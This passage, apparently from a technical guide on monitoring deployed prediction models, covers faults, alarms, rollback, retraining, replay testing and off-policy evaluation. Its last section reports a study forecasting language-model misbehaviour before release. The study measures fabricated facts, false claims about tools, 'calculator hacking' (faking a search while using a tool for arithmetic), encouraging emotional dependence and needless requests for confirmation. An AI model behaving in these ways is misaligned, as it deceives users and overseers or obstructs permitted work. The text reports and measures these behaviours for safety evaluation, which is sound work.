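If a failure like this happens about once a year and CUSUM gives a false alarm every six years, about 86% of alarms are real, so the hospital should switch at once. With two false alarms a day, almost no alarms would be real, and switching each time would do more harm than good. After a single unacceptable error, such as a score computed from another patient's data, staff should stop using the affected scores before they investigate.

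### Separating a pipeline fault from a real change

The fastest way to tell a broken feed from a real change is usually to compare the logged inputs with the system they came from. In the lactate example, the laboratory's records show 12 high results a day and the model's log shows 8. Timing and location also help. A fault often affects only one ward or starts at one moment, perhaps when somebody installs new software, and a new disease is unlikely to begin at that same moment.

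Automatic checks on the inputs can narrow the search without waiting for labels. Sadeghian and colleagues treat data as corrupt when an input's average or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value, when too many values are missing, or when an input stops changing. Some inputs stay constant for long periods even when nothing is wrong, so they compare each one with its own longest constant run. They also measure how much an input jumps from one case to the next, because a fault that shuffles values among cases leaves the average and variance unchanged but usually changes the jumps. A hospital could detect when patients have been mixed up in the same way, by checking whether one patient's successive readings have begun to jump around.

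These checks would probably miss the lactate fault, which changes only 4 results among 200 admissions a day, so someone still has to compare the records.

### Containing the harm

Staff can usually contain the harm before they know the full cause. They have three main options:

- A fallback is a simpler method that doesn't depend on the suspect part, such as the paper-based score.
- A rollback restores the previous version of the model or the software.
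- A human decision replaces the model's output, for example when a pharmacist answers every question about doses.

Several of Shankar and Garcia's interviewees kept an older or simpler model ready for this purpose. Others ran a separate model for each customer, so that a failure for one customer would not affect the others.

Rollback works well when performance dropped just after a release and the inputs are sound. It would not help in the lactate example, because the previous model would receive the same false values. If that model relied more heavily on lactate, it would miss even more patients. An old version can also fail on new data formats. If the hospital has changed its ward codes since the last release, the restored model may treat every ward as unknown. After a real change in patients or treatment, the previous model is likely to be more out of date than the current one.

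Without labels, frequent disagreement with the old model is not enough reason to roll back a new one automatically. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that if the relationship between inputs and outcomes reverses, a correct new model disagrees with the outdated one on almost every case. When they have no labels, they withdraw a new model only if it gives everybody the same answer, the old model's answers still vary, and the two often disagree.

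Engineers often contain a problem with a hand-written rule. One interviewee described a system that kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. The team added a rule that matched similar spellings, because relabelling the data and retraining would have taken far more work. The hospital could likewise flag every patient whose lactate is above 4 mmol/L in the laboratory's own system. Such rules tend to stay in place, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model had improved. Each rule should therefore have an owner and a review date.

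### Correcting predictions that people have already acted on

Wrong scores remain after the fault is stopped, and the point-in-time record shows which patients the fault affected. At four wrong results a day and an average stay of four days, about 16 of the hospital's 800 current inpatients have a false lactate value. Engineers can rescore these patients from the laboratory's records in minutes, and nurses can visit those with the highest corrected scores first.

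Over the 21 days there were about 84 wrong results. Most of those patients have gone home, and about 42 deteriorated in hospital. A doctor should review these 42 cases, and the hospital may have to inform the families and the authorities. For the others, the hospital should check whether anybody made a later decision because of the low score, such as an early discharge.

What a correction can achieve depends on the decision. A bank can invite a wrongly refused customer to apply again. If the assistant told a nurse the wrong dose, a pharmacist can call the nurse, but must do so before the next dose is given. Engineers should add each corrected score to the log as a new entry, as they do for a corrected laboratory result.

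### Repairing or retraining

Before changing anything, engineers should save the faulty version and its logs. If the cause is a pipeline fault, they repair the feed. When there are several faults, they can estimate the gain from each repair to help choose where to start.

Retraining on faulty data can make matters worse, as with the streaming service's false zeros. Suppose that 174 patients a day have a normal lactate and 1 of them usually deteriorates. A fault then records 4 patients with high values as normal, and 2 of those deteriorate. The records now contain 3 deteriorations among 178 patients, so the recorded risk rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. Even after the repair, a model retrained on these records would estimate the risk for patients with a normal lactate at almost three times its true value, and nurses might visit some of them needlessly.

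Automatic retraining makes this mistake easy to make. In Shankar and Garcia's interviews, retraining schedules ranged from every hour to every few months, and nobody described a scientific method for choosing them. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". Another team retrained every day to avoid worrying about stale models. At the hospital, a model retrained daily would start to learn from the false lactates as soon as their outcomes arrived. Engineers should therefore mark the faulty period in the log, and correct its inputs or leave it out of training and reference data.

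If the world really has changed, retraining is usually the right response, but the hospital needs enough labels from after the change. The program built by Sadeghian and colleagues retrains a model only when a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. A new model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old one stays available in case it has to be restored. After a rollback caused by corrupt data, the program blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a time limit runs out.

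This cautious cycle takes about 17,000 admissions, or 12 weeks, with the default settings for the two trials, the hospital's 14-day label delay and the smallest training window the conditions allow. The hospital would need its fallback throughout, and a change that lasted only one winter might be over before the new model was ready.

It doesn't always improve results, either. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their policy with six others on 13 data streams, scoring each by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the retraining penalty was low, policies that retrained often did best. When retraining once lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trials, and with them any chance of rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to contain corrupt data, their policy rolled models back but scored lower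 than policies that retrained. It outscored all three of the alternatives of automatic retraining, scheduled retraining and doing nothing on only four streams, and only within a limited range of higher retraining penalties.

Those results are a reason not to add trials and holds to every model. They apply less to a hospital, because the experiments counted every wrong prediction equally. A bad new model that misses patients for a week does far more harm than delaying a small improvement by a week, and doctors need time to check any new model before they trust it.

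After the repair, outcomes from the faulty period keep arriving for another 14 days. If the monitor counts misses by the date staff confirmed them, the CUSUM will keep rising after the feed is fixed, and someone may undo a repair that worked. The team should count misses by prediction date and restart the sum from zero on the day of the repair.

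## Replaying past data through a predictive model

A historical replay can cover every winter in the invented hospital's records, and the outcomes are already in the database. Live monitoring covers only one winter a year, and each outcome takes 14 days to arrive. Replaying a year of admissions requires about 3.5 million scores, which takes about five hours of computing at 5 milliseconds per score.

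Teams use replay to test a candidate model before release, to find out whether their monitors would have raised an alarm in a past crisis and how early, and to measure how models age by training at one date and testing at later ones. The procedure is nearly the same each time:

1. Choose the periods. They should include known upheavals, such as an epidemic or a change of record software, and ordinary months for comparison.
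2. Restore the inputs as they stood at each moment, using point-in-time records.
3. Fit the model only on cases whose outcomes staff had confirmed before the period began, then run it over the cases in time order.
4. Attach the outcomes. In a test of a monitor, release each outcome on the day when staff confirmed it.
5. Compare the results by day, by slice and by severity.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong with a candidate model. If data scientists trained the model last month, it has already learned from the patients of an epidemic three years ago, so its results on them will be too good. They have to refit it on data from before the epidemic, using the same method and inputs. Strictly speaking, the replay then tests how they build the model rather than the exact model that would go live.

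Any change to the model during a replay must also affect only later predictions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) replays loans issued from 2010 to 2018, one year at a time, so a change made after the 2014 results affects predictions only from 2015 onwards. One of the policies it tests retrains the model on the previous three years of loans, so the model for 2015 is trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. A stricter replay would also check when each outcome became known, since a loan issued in December 2014 has had little time to default by January 2015.

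Before step 5, the team should decide whether to count results per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives two AUROCs for the same model on the same hospital stays, 0.86 using only each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 using every score. The positive predictive value was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second. The lower figures are closer to what a nurse who reads every score on the screen would see.

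The team also has to decide how early a flag must come to count as a catch. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares several cut-offs. Under one definition of sepsis, dropping scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but dropping scores after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The team can avoid picking a single cut-off by reporting the lead time. In the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised the sepsis.

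### An epidemic winter

Three winters ago, a respiratory virus spread for eight weeks through the town where the hypothetical hospital is located. The data scientists refit the current model and a candidate on patients from before that autumn, and set the thresholds so that both models produce the same number of flags. They also compute the old paper-based score, because staff would go back to it if the model failed.

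| Week of the epidemic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deteriorations | 60 | 68 | 80 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 68 | 648 |
| Missed by the current model | 13 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 26 | 17 | 196 |
| Missed by the candidate | 13 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 26 | 21 | 16 | 163 |
| Missed by the paper score | 17 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 24 | 19 | 186 |

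Over the eight weeks, the current model's sensitivity is 70% and the candidate's is 75%. The candidate catches 58 patients whom the current model misses, and misses 25 whom the current model catches. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000. However, all 83 patients come from one epidemic of one virus, so the result is good evidence about that winter but much weaker evidence about the next.

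The totals don't show how serious each miss was. Suppose 10 of the current model's misses and 12 of the candidate's ended in an unexpected death on the ward. That difference could easily be due to chance. But if four of the 12 were surgical patients whom the current model had flagged, the surgeons would want an explanation before the candidate went live.

The choice of period can also decide the result. In an ordinary week, the candidate misses 12.2 patients and the current model 11.2. Over a year with one such epidemic, the candidate misses 33 fewer patients than the current model in the eight epidemic weeks and 44 more in the other 44 weeks. A team that replayed only the epidemic would release a model that misses more patients over the year, even if the virus came back every winter. The team picked that winter because it already knew what had happened, which nobody running a live model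 can know in advance. It is safer to write down a rule for choosing periods before seeing any results, such as replaying every month of the last five years, and then to weight each kind of period by how often the hospital expects it.

### Whether the monitors would have raised an alarm

The hospital can run its monitors on data from the same winter, releasing each week's outcomes 14 days after the week ends. It counts false alarms over two quiet years. The last two columns show how many misses staff would have avoided in the rest of the epidemic if they had switched from the current model on the day of the alarm.

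| Monitor | First alarm | Missed by then | False alarms in two quiet years | Avoided with the paper score | Avoided with the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily share of admissions with low oxygen | Day 9 | 18 | 6 | 15 | 33 |
| At least 16 misses in a week | Day 28 | 85 | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| At least 19 misses in a week | Day 35 | 120 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| CUSUM | Day 35 | 120 | 0 | 5 | 13 |

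CUSUM and the limit of 19 misses raise the alarm on the same day. One gave a single false alarm in two years and the other gave none, which is too little evidence to choose between them. The false-alarm rates calculated earlier (one every two years and one every six) are a better guide.

The replay also reveals a problem with the fallback. Going back to the paper score on day 35 would have avoided only 5 of the remaining 76 misses, because the score was barely better than the model in those weeks. Although the hospital has just found reason not to release the candidate, it would make a better fallback for an epidemic.

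With that fallback, the early oxygen alarm looks attractive, but its false alarms cause extra misses. If staff switch at every alarm and need three weeks to find out that it was false, six false alarms in two years cause about 18 extra misses, or 9 a year. In an epidemic, the oxygen alarm saves 20 more patients than waiting for CUSUM, so switching automatically is worthwhile only if such epidemics come at least every two years or so. Otherwise staff should investigate first.

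Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ran a CUSUM monitor on a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation, using real surgical records from a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. The monitor raised an alarm during the pandemic when they left the model unchanged. A continually retrained version of the model adapted and stayed well calibrated.

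If a team adjusts a threshold until it catches a known epidemic, testing on that same epidemic will make the threshold look more reliable than it is. The team can avoid this by setting the threshold on one epidemic and testing it on another, but not if the hospital's records contain only one.

Replay also cannot test a monitor against an event without precedent. No earlier flu winter had combined cancelled operations with unusually sick patients, as spring 2020 did. The team can partly fill the gap by editing past data, such as by removing all planned operations from the epidemic winter or freezing the laboratory feed in its fifth week, but this tests the monitors only on events that somebody has imagined. The outcomes in an edited replay are also partly guesses, because nobody knows how many of the remaining patients would have deteriorated on half-empty wards.

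### How models age

A replay can measure how a model ages by fitting it at one date and testing it at several later dates. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at this across several industries. It used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays, 11 on share prices, 4 on waiting times in a hospital's outpatient clinics and 2 on the weather in Basel. It tested four common types of model on each dataset, including a linear regression and a neural network.

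They simulated 20,000 deployments. Each one picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model dT days later. The result was the relative error

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A value of 1 means that the model is as good as when it was new, and 2 means that its mean squared error has doubled.

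Vela and colleagues found that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, although they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed quickly. In some cases the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so a team watching the median would have missed the decline. The type of model also mattered. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate.

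Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. A hospital that tests a model exactly 12 months after training could therefore get a reassuring result that it would not have gotten at six months.

The 91% figure is less informative than it looks because the paper does not specify how large a rise in error counts as degradation. The same relative error can also mean very different losses of accuracy, since the models at first explained anywhere from 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. If the mean squared error doubles and the variation in outcomes stays the same, the share explained falls from 90% to 80% for the best models, which may hardly matter, but from 70% to 40% for the weakest.

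Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data and is really caused by the models. The share prices are a reason for caution about this claim, because two of the four types of model are built from decision trees, which normally cannot predict values far outside the range they were trained on. When a share price keeps rising, the predictions of such a model must fall behind, and whether to call this ageing or drift seems to be mostly a choice of terms.

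Testing one model on later and later data also mixes its age with the difficulty of each period. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a temporal drift matrix, which separates the two. Each row is a model trained on all data up to some date, and each column is a period on which every model is tested. For the invented hospital, sensitivity might look like this:

| Trained on data up to the end of | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
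| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| 2023 | | 79% | 72% |
| 2024 | | | 78% |

The top row falls by 9 points in two years. Part of that drop could come from a harder mix of patients in 2025. In the last column, all the models are tested on the same patients, and the newest model beats the oldest by 7 points. It also beats the model trained up to 2023 by 6 points, although that model is only a year older. Something probably changed during 2024, so the hospital should look for a new treatment or coding system rather than just retrain more often.

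Later studies have found that some models get worse over time and others don't. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) found that tree-based models using only the structure of the rail network did not get worse over time, while most models that combined many kinds of input did. The weather inputs shifted significantly in nearly 85% of the transitions between periods, while the core operational and structural inputs stayed stable in over 93%. A team could use a replay like this to drop inputs that make a model get worse faster, if the model stays accurate enough without them.

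More data does not always make a newer model better, either. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) tests five tools that look for security holes in program code. Labels in this field change because programmers find holes in code they had thought safe, so the study trains each tool on the labels known at a given date and tests it on what people knew one period later. Performance on these tests showed no significant trend as the training data grew over the years. A test that uses only the labels available at training time cannot measure how a tool would do in the following period.

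### Rolling backtests at Uber

Forecasters call a replay with repeated training and testing a rolling backtest. There are two common ways to move the training period forward:

| | Expanding window | Sliding window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To forecast July | Train on January–June | Train on January–June |
| To forecast August | Train on January–July | Train on February–July |
| To forecast September | Train on January–August | Train on March–August |

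An expanding window gives the model more data. A sliding window drops old data that may no longer apply, but one that is too short can leave out a whole season.

*Building a Backtesting Service to Measure Model Performance at Uber-scale* (He, Xiao and Kodavanti, 2020) describes a service that the ride-hailing company Uber built to run both kinds of backtest. Uber's finance teams use forecasts to decide how much to spend in each city. A data scientist uploads a model and requests a backtest. The service fetches the data, splits it into windows, has Uber's machine-learning platform train the model and make predictions for each window, and then calculates and stores the errors. It can handle more than 10 models, 20 windows and 200 cities at once, which amounts to more than 40,000 rounds of training and testing. Uber wanted enough capacity for 10 million.

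One of the most popular measures among Uber's data scientists is the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = average of |actual − forecast| / actual

The error is 8% for the model and 9% for the naive forecast over the six days of intensive-care bed numbers in the section on stale predictions. This measure fails when an actual value is zero, as in a city where Uber has not yet launched, so the service offers more than ten error measures.

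By February 2020, Uber's planners regularly used six forecast models that had been run through the backtesting service. He et al. do not report how much the backtests improved the forecasts. Splitting data by date does not remove corrections made later, so a financial backtest also needs point-in-time records.

### Replay and shadow runs

In a shadow run, a new model scores live cases while staff or software continue to act only on the old model's output. A replay and a shadow run answer similar questions about a candidate:

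| | Replay | Shadow run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for four weeks of hospital cases | About 20 minutes of computing | Four weeks, plus 14 days for the last outcomes |
| Main cost | Restoring old inputs | Running two models on live data |
| Inputs | Restored, so they may differ from what a live model would have received | Live, with real delays and gaps |
| Upheavals | Any in the records | Only those that happen during the run |

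The best reason to do a shadow run is that its inputs are realistic. A replay with badly restored inputs would not have predicted the lower live AUROCs of Stanford's laboratory models.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, from October 2025, describes the checks on a platform that runs over 400 applications and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Before release, every model has to pass validation, including a backtest on past production data. Over 75% of critical online applications also used shadow runs, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of that year. A new model then handles a small share of live traffic. If error rates, response times or processor use exceed a limit, the platform automatically restores the old version.

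Uber separately tracks calibration and the distribution of scores after release. Its automatic shadow runs mainly compare a candidate model's predictions with those of the production model, which shows that the two differ but not which one is right.

Uber also gives groups of models a safety score, based on four figures:

- the share of production models that a team has evaluated on past data in the last 30 days
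- the share of releases that went through a shadow run
- the share of code that unit tests cover
- the share of production models with performance monitoring and alerts

The score measures whether the checks are in place, not whether they catch problems. Uber says that problems that used to go unnoticed for days now surface within hours, but it gives no figures for failures that still reached users.

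Shadow runs can use fewer computing resources, at some loss of realism. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) explains that a shadow run usually lasts days or weeks. The shadow model reuses the inputs already fetched for the live model, and it may score only a sample of cases. Uber can also pause it when the system is overloaded. At a hospital, such pauses could leave the busiest days of an epidemic out of the comparison.

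Sampling suits companies with a lot of traffic. The fraud team at the delivery company DoorDash revises and backtests a model in minutes to hours, then starts a shadow run on 1% of live traffic. A 1% sample at the invented hospital would be only two admissions a day.

How long a shadow run takes also depends on how quickly its predictions can be labelled. In *Shadow mode deployments*, nlathia describes text classifiers that decided when to send customers an automatic answer. The team had trained them on old conversations with unreliable tags. It ran the classifiers without sending any answers and had people check a sample of their decisions, which gave precision and recall within days. The post recommends shadow runs over reconstructing scenarios from historical data, which makes sense when a person can judge a case by reading it. A doctor cannot tell on Monday whether a patient will deteriorate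 on Thursday, so the hospital would do better to start with replays and keep shadow runs for candidates that pass.

### Outcomes that past decisions changed

Both methods compare predictions with what happened, which depends partly on the old model. Suppose staff at the invented hospital treat two flagged patients a day so early that they never deteriorate. In the records, both flags look like false positives. A candidate model that raises all the same flags except those two would therefore appear more accurate than the current model, even though it would miss two patients a day who needed treatment.

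| | Current model, as recorded | Candidate, as recorded | Current model, if nobody had acted | Candidate, if nobody had acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags per day | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Deteriorations per day | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 84% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 36% | 42% | 36% |

In a replay, the candidate seems to catch as many patients as the current model with fewer needless checks. In use, it would miss two more patients a day, the ones the current model helps most. A shadow run would be misleading in the same way, because staff would still be acting on the current model's flags.

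Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction that a patient will deteriorate can change the outcome, because staff may act on it. In such cases, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that a team has to define its target causally, for example as the number of patients who would have deteriorated without an alert. The definition it chooses determines which data the team can use and which assumptions it has to make.

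One simple approach is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment did not affect. Feng and colleagues show that this fails for overall measures such as the AUROC, because untreated patients mostly have low scores, but that it can work for calibration at a given score. Suppose half of the patients with a score of 15% get early treatment. If 15% of the untreated half deteriorated last year and 22% do this year, the model has probably started to underestimate the risk.

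That conclusion depends on how doctors choose whom to treat. It holds if, among patients with the same score, the choice is unrelated to their risk or depends only on recorded facts that the monitor accounts for. It also holds if doctors act on something unrecorded, such as how a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. The untreated patients are then healthier than average in both years, and the bias cancels out of the comparison. But if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients, the untreated group becomes healthier, which can hide a real rise in risk. If staff trust the model so much that they treat almost everybody with a high score, few untreated cases remain and the monitor takes longer to detect a decline.

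### Estimating what another policy would have achieved

If the old system sometimes acted at random, a team can estimate what would have happened under a different rule. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduces such a method for the front page of Yahoo!, which highlighted one news article for each visitor. The log records whether a visitor clicked on the article they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on another one.

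For a small share of visitors, Yahoo! picked the article at random from about 20. The replay estimator goes through this log one visit at a time:

1. Give the new algorithm the visitor's details and ask which article it would show.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor saw, keep the visit and count any click. The algorithm may learn from it.
3. If it picks another article, discard the visit, and do not let the algorithm learn from it.
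4. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

When each of K articles is equally likely to be shown, every visit has a 1/K probability of being kept, whoever the visitor is. The kept visits are therefore a random sample of all visits, and the estimated click rate is right on average. If Yahoo! had shown sports news only to sports fans, the kept visits would have contained no data on how other people respond to it.

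Replaying discards most of the data, keeping about 2 million of 40 million events for an algorithm that chooses among 20 articles. Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the click rates of a system serving visitors over the same ten days. The two were very close on each day, even though the mathematics assumes a fixed set of articles and independent visits, which was not quite true of either. In further comparisons, the estimates did not match the live rates exactly because business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page. The ratio between them was still nearly the same for different algorithms on the same day, which is enough to rank the algorithms.

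Inverse-propensity weighting extends the idea to unequal probabilities. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the estimate for n logged cases as

V = (1/n) × Σ [outcome × match / p]

Here p is the probability that the old system would choose the action it took, and match is 1 if the new policy would choose the same action and 0 otherwise. As in the weighted sample of patients' charts, a case with a p of 10% counts ten times.

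Suppose the invented hospital wants to lower its threshold for flagging patients from 10% to 5%. Nurses don't have time to check every patient between 5% and 10%, so for about 100 days the hospital draws lots to decide which of them to check. Patients on surgical wards have a higher chance of being checked because those wards have more nurses.

| | Patients | Chance of a check | Checked | Checked patients who deteriorated | Weight | Estimate if all were checked |
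| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical | 500 | 50% | 250 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Medical | 500 | 10% | 50 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 300 | 9 | | 50 |

Among the checked patients, 3% deteriorated. The weighted estimate is higher, at 50 in 1,000 (5%), because medical patients are at higher risk and few of them were checked. If 7% would deteriorate without any checks, the lower threshold seems to help. But the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, nearly all from the 50 medical patients. One more deterioration among them would raise the estimate to 6%.

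The probabilities must be known and above zero. If the hospital wrongly believed that medical patients had a 20% chance of a check, it would give them a weight of 5 and arrive at 3%. Every patient with a score above 10% already gets a check, so the log contains no unchecked patients in that group, and weighting cannot show what would have happened to them without a check. The replay estimator also needs known, nonzero probabilities, and its basic form requires every action to be equally likely.

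When doctors decide by judgement, the team has to estimate the probability of each decision from the records. Feng and colleagues consider this difficult for medical alerts because it is hard to anticipate how doctors' trust in a model will change.

Dudík and colleagues reduce the damage from a wrong estimate by adding a model that predicts outcomes. Their doubly robust estimate starts from the outcome that this model predicts under the new policy. It then corrects the prediction with the weighted errors from the matching cases:

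V = (1/n) × Σ [predicted outcome under the new policy + (outcome − predicted outcome) × match / p]

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is roughly the product of the two models' errors. If the predicted risk is off by 2 percentage points and the probabilities are off by 10%, the estimate is off by about 0.2 points. Using only the predictions would give an error of 2 points, and using only weighting would give an error of about 0.5 points when the true rate is 5%.

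In tests on nine public datasets, the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from weighting alone, and both were right on average. The researchers set the probabilities themselves, so the tests did not include the hardest part of the problem. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extends the method to policies that change as they learn, and uses more of the logged data in exchange for a small bias.

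Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing actions entirely at random may not be feasible where mistakes have serious consequences. The hospital can randomly choose which patients just below the threshold to check, since it has too few nurses to check them all and clinicians don't know whether a check helps. It can't withhold checks from patients with high scores to get better data, so for them it has to rely on comparisons among untreated patients and on doctors' review of individual charts.

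## Replaying past conversations through a language model

Conversations are harder to replay through a new model than hospital records are, because each user message after the first responds to the original model's last answer. A patient's next blood pressure reading is much the same whichever model computes the risk score, so a team can run a candidate model through a whole winter of hospital records.

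Suppose a nurse asks the invented hospital's drug assistant for the dose of a painkiller. The current model asks how much the patient weighs, and the nurse types "48 kg". A candidate model might instead give a table of doses by weight straight away. The recorded "48 kg" would then answer a question the candidate never asked, and later messages would fit even less well. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives a programming example in which a user complains that an agent has committed a code change too early, which makes no sense if a new agent has waited. Tools cause the same problem, because if the new agent edits a different file, the recorded test results describe code it never wrote.

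Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon a new model's actions differ from the recorded ones. Two small language models worked on bugs in open-source programs. Gonuguntla restored the files to their state 30% or 70% of the way through each run, then let either the same model or the other one continue. After an early switch to the other model, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. Only 3–8% of the recorded steps after an early switch came before the first difference. Replaying the rest would have tested the new model in situations that never arose in its own run.

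Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from a separate recording of the new model on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the result was a success. There were only five such cases because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so the figures on divergence are the stronger evidence.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The simplest way around the problem is to regenerate one answer and stop before the user would reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this to forecast the behaviour of a new model. The method has five steps:

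1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it flags the candidate's answers. That share is the forecast.
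5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

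For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer. Because the same graders produce the forecast and the result, a good match shows that OpenAI can predict how often its graders will flag an answer. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it misses them in both the forecast and the result.

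Regenerating only one answer also hides problems that build up over a conversation. For example, a candidate model might reinforce a user's delusion a little more with each reply, but in the replay it would always start from the old model's more sober replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

### Forecasts and outcomes

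The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
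| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast predicted that this behaviour would become rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. Most errors were much smaller, and the typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

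Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, for 27 cases in total. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those, and the existing tests in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

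The gap between 12 and 7 depends partly on the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not show any change. This accounts for three of the hard prompts' six mistakes. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. Nine of the 13 cases come from the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed afterwards.

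A tougher rival is the assumption that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the observed share s with

loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better, and a forecast far below the real rate raises the loss a lot. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test for an improvement). Three common behaviours largely determined this result. In units of 0.00001, the simulation's loss was 100 higher on fabricated facts, 57 higher on calculator hacking, and 97 lower on false claims about tools. The other 17 categories together changed the total by about 5 units.

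In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation gave a better estimate than the assumption of no change. This result has limited use because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Looking only at these categories also favors the simulation, since the assumption of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

The simulation predicted a large change (at least a factor of 1.5) from GPT-5.2's actual rate to GPT-5.4's in 8 of the 20 categories. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of those 8. This check is stricter than the paper's test of direction, which compares two simulations, so a bias in both cancels out. For harassment, for example, the simulated rate was nearly the same for both models (37.6 and 36.5), so the apparent fall in the table comes from a bias in the simulation.

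Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.13), but the April ones did (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The final comparison with the hard prompts gives p = 0.047, which the researchers say should not count as confirmation.

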